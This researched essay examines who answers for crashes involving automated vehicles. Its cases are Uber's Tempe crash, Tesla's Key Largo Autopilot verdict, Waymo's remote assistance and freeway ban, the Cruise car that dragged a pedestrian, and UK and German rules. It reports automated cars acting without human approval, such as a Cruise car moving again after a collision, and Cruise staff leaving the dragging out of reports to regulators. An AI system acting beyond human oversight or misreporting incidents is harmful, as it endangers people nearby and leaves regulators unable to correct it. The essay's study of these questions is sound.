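The sensors tracked Herzberg until the crash, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It based each prediction partly on the type of object. It predicted that a vehicle in the next lane would probably continue along it, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been. It kept reclassifying Herzberg as she walked steadily across the road, so it kept losing the record of movement that would have shown her direction.

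Uber's engineers also did not include crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. The software could predict such a crossing only by tracking a person it had consistently labelled a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw people do so.

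### Why the car did not brake

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had identified a collision course. Uber's engineers had programmed it to treat a situation as an emergency if it called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity, or for a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real and give the operator a chance to take over. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe, although police tests showed that the car could brake at about 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity on that road.

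The engineers feared false alarms, in which a car brakes hard for a hazard that does not exist. The fear was reasonable. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though such collisions have many causes. But the braking rule put people in front of the car at more risk to reduce the risk to people behind it, and neither group had any say in the rule.

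The design also relied on Vasquez as its main safeguard, but the software did not alert her when the one-second pause began. The only alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The same Volvo model comes with its own emergency braking. Uber had this system switch off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was testing its own product, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that a standard Volvo avoided a moving dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. Uber had relied on a person for the final say and had switched off a system that would probably have saved Herzberg even with an equally distracted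 driver. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on priorities for the brakes so that both systems could run together.

### What the operator was doing

Vasquez had time to prevent the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Vasquez's account was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no such activity.

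The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to guard against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that rarely fails. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgment impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

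Complacency was foreseeable, because people become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so better software tends to make its supervisors less watchful. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to log unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom reviewed the recordings. In the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

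### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, 2023). The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post from the Arizona State Law Journal.

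Uber faced no criminal charge. Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, announced in March 2019 that she saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. It stopped all road testing the day after the crash, closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid Vasquez off. In December 2018 it resumed testing with two people in each car, at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Two years later it sold its self-driving division to Aurora, a rival developer.

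Because of the settlement, no jury weighed Uber's design choices against Vasquez's inattention. The NTSB's findings could not take the place of a verdict, because the agency does not assign legal fault and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. A columnist for ZDNet Korea objects that only the driver was prosecuted, while the failures of the company and the regulators were only described in reports and news articles.

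### Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly injured. "I was driving, I dropped my phone, and looked down," McGee told the police, as quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025).

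McGee had set the car to 45 mph and then pressed the accelerator, CleanTechnica (2025) reported. At 62 mph a car carries nearly twice as much kinetic energy as at 45. But Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's summary of *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* McGee said the car gave him no warning.

Much of the legal dispute was about what the car should have done once McGee pressed the accelerator. Tesla argued that he had overridden Autopilot. But a driver groping for a phone on the floor is not making a judgment about an SUV ahead, so a rule that the accelerator always overrides Autopilot may not respect his authority, even though it seems to. The tracking condition says that a system should respond to human reasons. McGee's reasons surely included not killing anyone, so a car that responded only to the pressure of his foot may have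 acted against his wishes.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed some claims but let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers. She wrote that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters that she allowed the warning claim partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

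In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the victims, 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

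Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the court in July that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied in September that liability pushes companies to make safer products.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation alone, the $200 million in punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. The victims' side maintains that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. On 9 November 2026, with the appeal still pending, Tesla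 again urged the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

### Were the drivers moral crumple zones?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people can blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator, who can absorb blame, to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the passengers. But a car's crumple zone protects people, whereas blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

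A person is a moral crumple zone only if they had little power to prevent the harm and receive more than their real share of the blame. Vasquez does not meet the first condition if we look only at the last six seconds. She had a clear view, a working brake and enough time, and she was watching television against her employer's rules.

Over the preceding months, though, she had much less power than Uber. She did not choose to work alone, switch off Volvo's emergency braking or program the one-second pause. Uber knew that other operators looked at their phones. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether anyone in her seat could reasonably have reacted instantly. The NTSB's figures suggest that she would have had a few seconds if she had been watching, so she didn't need to. Expecting her to react in that time was much more reasonable than expecting one person to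 keep watching, lap after lap, a car that usually needed no help.

If Vasquez had looked down for those five seconds to record an event on the tablet, as her job sometimes required, the car would still have hit Herzberg, and Vasquez would have been a moral crumple zone in the full sense. As it happened, she deserved some blame. The term still describes how the criminal law treated her, because prosecutors charged only her out of several contributors, and so she also absorbed blame that belonged to the others.

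McGee had less excuse than Vasquez in that he pressed the accelerator himself. But Vasquez was a trained employee with a duty to watch for failures, and McGee was a customer who says he trusted the product. The tracing condition requires someone who understands the machine and accepts being answerable for it. If McGee really misunderstood what Autopilot could do, whether he met that condition was already in doubt before he dropped the phone. An engineer at Tesla may have understood the system, but Tesla insisted that the driver was responsible.

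With that insistence, a company might try to use a driver as a moral crumple zone. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes blaming the driver as Tesla's strategy in these cases. The strategy worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, but failed in the Key Largo case. The jury there held McGee responsible for most of the harm but also held Tesla liable for part of it.

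The two outcomes differ partly because of who brought the case. In Arizona, prosecutors chose whom to charge, and the family's settlement removed the company from court. In Florida, the victims had already settled with the driver, so they had good reason to focus the trial on the manufacturer.

### How people divide the blame

The two cases differ in too many details to show how people in general would divide blame between a driver and a car, but psychologists can vary one detail at a time. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or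 machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

The Tempe crash was a shared mistake, in which the software misjudged Herzberg and the driver failed to correct it. Awad and colleagues warned that if juries set the standards for such cars case by case, the public might react too weakly to faulty software, and they suggested national rules instead. The Key Largo verdict is some evidence against that fear, but it is only one verdict, and the jurors heard weeks of testimony about Tesla's design, while participants in the experiment read only a brief description.

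In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues tested whether people take account of how automation weakens a driver's ability to respond. Participants recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash but still blamed the driver most, which makes the study a closer match to Elish's idea than either real crash.

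In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado found that participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver who made the same mistake. Together, the experiments suggest that people blame software more when it drives alone than when a careless person is supervising it. If that is right, a company has an incentive to keep a supervisor in the car even when the supervisor adds little safety.

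### How long it takes to take over

How much safety a supervisor adds depends largely on how quickly they can take over. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over in 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent and slower when they had a phone or other device in their hands.

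Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency handovers, which are most of the handovers a designer has to plan for. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph, and the car occasionally asked them to take the wheel. Some took about two seconds and others about 26 seconds. Reading a magazine slowed them down and made their times more variable.

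Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are driving well. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over.

By these figures, the Tempe alarm looks almost useless. It sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a third of the fastest average takeover time in the 129 studies. An alarm at the moment of first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, might have worked. The NTSB calculated that a driver who began full braking within 3.5 seconds of that moment could have stopped in time, so an average takeover would have left just under a second to spare. A driver looking at a phone would have had less time to spare, or none. An alarm set to sound that early would also have gone off for many harmless objects, and drivers learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

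Most takeover studies measure how fast people respond to a request to take control, but the more dangerous failures happen when the system makes no request. For over four seconds at Tempe, the software did not treat Herzberg as an obstacle, so it gave no warning.

### Measuring whether control is meaningful

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures of this kind in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They asked whether meaningful human control can be measured while a person is driving, instead of being reconstructed after a crash.

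The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands. The simulated car kept to 50 km/h on a two-way country road, and the drivers had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. They could steer but had no pedals. Each person drove once without automation and eight times with it. On every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected him, and hit him unless the driver intervened.

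The automation worked in two ways, each used for four drives. In shared control, the driver and the software turned the wheel together, so the driver could feel where the software was steering and correct it continuously. In traded control, the software steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough on the wheel, then gave up control completely. It took the wheel back gradually once the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

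Under shared control, drivers reacted much faster to the failure, by 1.33 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between drives. They also kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. A person who is already steering does not have to return to the task, which suggests that designers should not leave a supervisor with nothing to do.

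The researchers also asked the drivers to rate from 1 to 10 how much control they had, how responsible they felt and whether the car understood them. They had predicted 15 links between these ratings and what the drivers did, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. How often drivers stepped in had no detectable link with how responsible they felt. Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure tended to report more control. George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one.

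These results suggest that asking drivers is an unreliable way to check for meaningful human control. The simulated car followed a fixed path and had no understanding of its drivers, but gentler steering forces made them feel understood. A manufacturer could tune the wheel until drivers felt in charge, without giving them any more power to prevent a crash. Drivers' sense of responsibility also faded easily. In their written answers, some said they felt less responsible on a dull straight road or when their hands were off the wheel, though one felt more responsible because they distrusted the system.

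George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for a method, because they had few participants, mostly from one university community. The experiment also made it easier to stay alert than it is on a real road. The researchers had warned participants that the car might cause collisions, and each drove for about 14 minutes in total. Vasquez, by contrast, had completed her route 73 times in autonomous mode after her training.

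## Driverless taxis with nobody at the wheel

Robotaxi companies avoid the problem of inattentive supervisors by removing the person behind the wheel. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, carries paying passengers in cars with an empty driver's seat. These cars operate at Level 4, meaning the software does all the driving within a limited area and must handle its own failures, usually by stopping somewhere safe. Nobody approves the car's actions or supervises it as it drives, but people make many of the choices beforehand and a few remotely.

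### Who decides what

The onboard software makes every choice that cannot wait, such as when to brake and how much room to give a cyclist. Remote staff answer questions that the software sends them. The company's engineers write and train the software, and its managers decide which roads the taxis use, what weather they drive in and how many remote staff there are.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a company may run driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge for rides. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. By approving this, the department accepted in advance the choices the software would make on millions of trips.

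### What remote staff can and cannot do

Companies call the work of the remote staff "remote assistance" and distinguish it from remote driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate its trucks from a distance. Waymo's letter to the same senator describes how a request works:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may ask even when it could carry on without an answer.
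2. The system passes the question to a free agent who has qualified to handle that type of request.
3. The car keeps driving and keeps working on the question. It resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.
4. Otherwise the agent studies the scene and answers, for example by suggesting a path round an obstacle. The exchange takes a matter of seconds.
5. The software checks the suggestion against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it.
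6. The agent returns to the pool and takes a question from another car.

The agents do not watch the cars between requests, so they cannot notice a mistake that the software has missed. They also cannot steer or brake. Waymo has one tool that comes close to driving. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's staff, however, can take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort if it is stationary or barely moving, and drive it at up to 10 mph.

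In a Waymo taxi, a remote agent advises the car and the car makes the final decision, the reverse of a Level 2 car. This protects passengers when the agent's information is out of date. Signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and about 250 milliseconds between a car and its centres in the Philippines.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for its fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half are in the Philippines, and a senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles of driving per hour for each agent on duty. The agents' job does not include supervising the cars, and there are too few of them to do so.

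Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told him that the number was a trade secret and was not material to understanding how well its software performs. But without it, outsiders cannot tell whether remote staff make one choice in a thousand trips or several on every trip, or compare their error rate with the software's.

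One error did become public. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus loading children with red lights flashing and stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that the car sent a query to an agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally, and nobody was hurt.

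The software had done the right thing until a person gave it a wrong answer. Markey asks in his report whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw a delayed picture, but the agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the mistake. The incident also weakens the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice, because a car that requests help when its software cannot reliably interpret a scene may have no good basis for rejecting bad advice.

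### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and Waymo's main rival at the time, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in front of a Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where the Cruise car hit her.

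*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. While the woman was crossing the car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. Almost five seconds before the car hit her, the software's predictions showed her and the Nissan on a collision course, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. She landed about 6.5 metres in front of the car 0.78 seconds before it hit her. If the car had braked at that instant, it would not have hit her, but the software sent the brake command half a second later. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her.

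Up to this point, a human driver might have done no better, and perhaps worse. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again, because the software had wrongly registered a collision from the side and Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the road after such a collision. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her body made a wheel spin, and the car stopped when the software detected the slip. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Even the engineering consultants Cruise hired accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stayed put to investigate.

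Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, and one recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Fortune (2024) also reported that the car was already pulling over by then. The staff had information that the software lacked, but the design gave them no chance to use it. Whoever wrote the rule that a car should leave its lane without waiting for advice came closest to deciding what would happen to the woman.

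Koopman suggests that the motive for such a rule was the city's anger at Cruise's cars, which had repeatedly stopped and blocked streets. He argues that the car should have needed a person's approval before moving again, and that Cruise had removed safety drivers too early. A driver in the seat could have prevented the dragging. Requiring approval would also have prevented it without anyone in the car, though it would have blocked a lane for a minute or two.

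A Waymo crash in January 2026 shows how a car and its remote staff can divide the work after a collision. A nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near a school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried across the road in front of it. A Waymo coming the other way braked from 17 mph but hit her, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and the Waymo stayed in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the Waymo to the side of the road. Koopman found no sign that Cruise's staff had called them at all after the San Francisco crash, where a bystander made the call.

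### What Cruise disclosed and what it paid

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission, found that Cruise's staff meant to let a video "speak for itself" in meetings with officials. In three of those meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud. They were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact, and they showed journalists a video that stopped before the dragging began. A written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, also left out the dragging. A paralegal drafted that report, but Koopman notes that a senior lawyer and the communications director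 had approved a version of the story that also omitted it.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 cars to change what they did after a collision. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut almost a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Three authorities penalised Cruise. The Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors suspended the charge for three years on condition that it cooperated and improved its safety programme (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To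 Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and General Motors, found no proof that anyone set out to mislead regulators. Yet ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of filing a false record with intent to influence an investigation. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but not those at General Motors. State regulators nevertheless rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).

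All three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise told officials, not for the car accelerating towards a pedestrian or for the rule that set it moving again. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement, which produced no public judgment on the design. Prosecutors in the Tempe case charged the person at the wheel with endangering someone, but in San Francisco nobody was at the wheel, and the criminal case was about Cruise's reporting.

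### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. In May 2026 several of its cars drove into closed lanes, seven of them in the Bay Area on one day, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled its whole fleet of nearly 3,900 cars for a software update. Its recall filing gave two possible reasons. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second reason involves values as well as perception, because somebody had decided, through code or training, how much weight the car should give to road workers' lane closures against the dangers of fast traffic.

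Freeway rides resumed in July. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, as reported in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The patrol cars were conducting a traffic break, driving across the lanes to hold vehicles back while a crew cleared debris. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

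A human driver understands a traffic break without instructions, because the reason for it is obvious. The Waymo did not respond to that reason, so it failed the tracking condition at that moment. Remote assistance did not protect against this kind of failure, because agents respond only to requests from the car, and a car that misreads a situation may not send one. The officers could intervene only by blocking the car with their own vehicles.

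On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway until it shows that its corrections work, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the new incidents had followed corrective action for the ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt, and paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Its cars still serve ordinary streets, and it can test on freeways with a person behind the wheel.

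The regulator does have the final say, but its powers are blunt and it acts slowly. Its decision came almost six months after the May incidents. The decision was at least narrower than Cruise's suspension, because rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict part of a company's operations.

### How Waymo measures its safety

Potter reports that Waymo claims 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95 per cent fewer serious ones. The 82 per cent figure covers more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026.

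*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's researchers compare the company's cars with human drivers. They count the crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and divide by the miles its cars drove without a human driver. For the human rate, they divide police-recorded crashes in the same cities by estimates of the miles people drove there, giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. A reduction of 82 per cent means that Waymo's crash rate is 18 per cent of the human rate.

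The human rate includes a correction because many people never report minor injuries to the police. NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, and correcting for this raises the human rate by nearly half. The correction favours the company, but if the latest figure uses the same one, removing it would still leave a reduction of about 74 per cent.

Another objection is that the comparison includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) partly answered this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Because Waymo took part, the study was not independent. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites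 the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars.

The evidence about deaths is much thinner. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers, who then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. A fleet with exactly that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death (*e* to the power of −1.09 × 2.75). So a fleet would need to drive that far without a death before statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer than people, and a single death would lengthen the distance. Waymo's record is only now reaching that distance.

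The average is also weak evidence about freeways. Waymo offered freeway rides for only about half a year of the period, so most of the miles must have been on ordinary streets. And a count of injury crashes leaves out a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone, however close the workers were. The injury record therefore doesn't contradict the freeway ban.

### Whether fewer injuries are enough

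If the 82 per cent figure is right, Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes over miles on which human drivers would have had 100. Anyone who insists on a driver for the sake of moral authority has to explain to the people in the other 82 crashes why that authority justified their injuries. This would be hard, because drivers seldom exercise moral judgment in the last second before a crash. They brake or swerve by reflex, or they are looking at a phone.

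A human driver has a general understanding of unusual events, and knows, for example, that a person who has just disappeared in front of the car is probably under it. Koopman argues that quick reactions and good sensors only make safety possible, and that the Cruise software failed to recognise and predict what was around it. But human drivers make many ordinary mistakes that Waymo's cars avoid, so a driver's understanding could be valuable and still save fewer people than the software does.

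The comparison with human drivers leaves out a third option, software that drives alone but waits for a person when waiting is safe. A person could not have approved the Cruise car's braking in the 0.78 seconds available, but could have approved its next movement, since a stationary car can usually wait. An average injury rate cannot justify leaving a person out of that second decision, because including one would not have reduced the software's advantage in ordinary driving. This does not mean that people should decide whenever there is time. The Austin car had time and requested a person's decision, which made things worse. Judging whether remote staff improve such decisions overall would require the figures that all seven companies withheld.

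Even if total injuries fall, particular people can face more risk. Road workers behind cones gain little from a taxi that drives well on ordinary streets, and they have not agreed to trade their safety for that of its passengers. Unlike one careless driver, software can also repeat a mistake across several cars, as it did when three entered the same closure. Both problems support the argument by Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, that self-driving cars should have to meet a higher standard than people. Shared software also lets one update correct thousands of cars, but the November incidents show that an update can fail.

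Sparrow's demand that someone be answerable for a death still applies even if the software drives better than any person. Meeting that demand, even when there is no driver, requires a law that identifies who must answer and for what.

### Who answers when there is no driver

Traffic law traditionally holds the driver responsible, so when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in the Bay Area in 2025, the police had nobody to ticket. California had passed a statute for such cases in 2024, but it took effect only in July 2026. Officers can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must report it to the DMV. The notice carries no fine of its own. Its force depends on the DMV's power to restrict or withdraw the company's permit, and the DMV can use past notices as evidence for doing so.

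The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by requiring that, before a self-driving vehicle reaches the road, a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which takes on this responsibility. If someone in the vehicle could take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". They cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but they must respond when it signals them to take control, and they still have duties such as insurance. If nobody in the vehicle could take over, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with breakdowns and other incidents.

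This arrangement avoids making the passenger or the remote worker a moral crumple zone. The company also meets Baum and colleagues' condition for answerability, since it had a real chance to shape what the car does. The Act's safety standard is stricter than Waymo's benchmark. It requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a group that excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who raise the average crash rate.

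If the Cruise crash had happened under this Act, the company could have been prosecuted for a specific offence of giving regulators false safety information or withholding it. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Government inspectors could also have investigated the causes of the crash without relying on a law firm that the company had chosen. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate an injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to prove a defect in the software.

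The 2024 Act relies mainly on regulators to deal with bad driving. They can fine a company, order it to correct a fault or withdraw its authorisation. The Act creates no offence for companies equivalent to causing death by dangerous driving. A bereaved family could therefore learn why a car killed someone, receive compensation and see the fleet stopped, without any court deciding whether the engineers had acted wrongly. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no company has yet faced action under it over a death.

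## Deciding in advance whom a car should protect

A company that takes responsibility for how its cars drive also has to decide in advance whom they should protect when they cannot keep everyone safe, which a human driver never has to do. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) gave the example of a driver on a hillside road who finds several children playing in it and can either steer over the cliff or risk killing them. The driver makes that decision personally. If the car drives itself, a programmer has already made the decision, or it results from the software's training. The commission worried that even a programmer who chooses correctly does so on someone else's behalf, in general terms and without seeing the road.

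A ZDNet Korea columnist writes that engineers decide whom a car will protect in a meeting room long before the crash, and that no design is neutral. A car that swerves to save a group kills whoever is in its new path, while one that never swerves hits the group. Unlike a panicking driver, the engineers have months to think and can ask other people what the car should do.

Philosophers have not agreed on an answer. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer away from five people on the track towards one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later varied the case. In one version a bystander can divert the tram with a switch, and in another the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a study in which about 90 per cent of people accepted the switch and about 10 per cent accepted the push. Philosophers still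 disagree about what justifies the difference, and Thomson eventually gave up the view that the bystander may divert the tram.

### Germany's rules

Germany's transport minister appointed the ethics commission in 2016. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC, the head of the consumer federation, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. A former constitutional court judge, Udo Di Fabio, chaired it. No member came from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists.

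Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in June 2017. Under these rules, authorities should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. If a collision is unavoidable, the software must allow damage to property or animals when that prevents injury to people. It must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. When asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, said it should not decide by such characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable (TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*).

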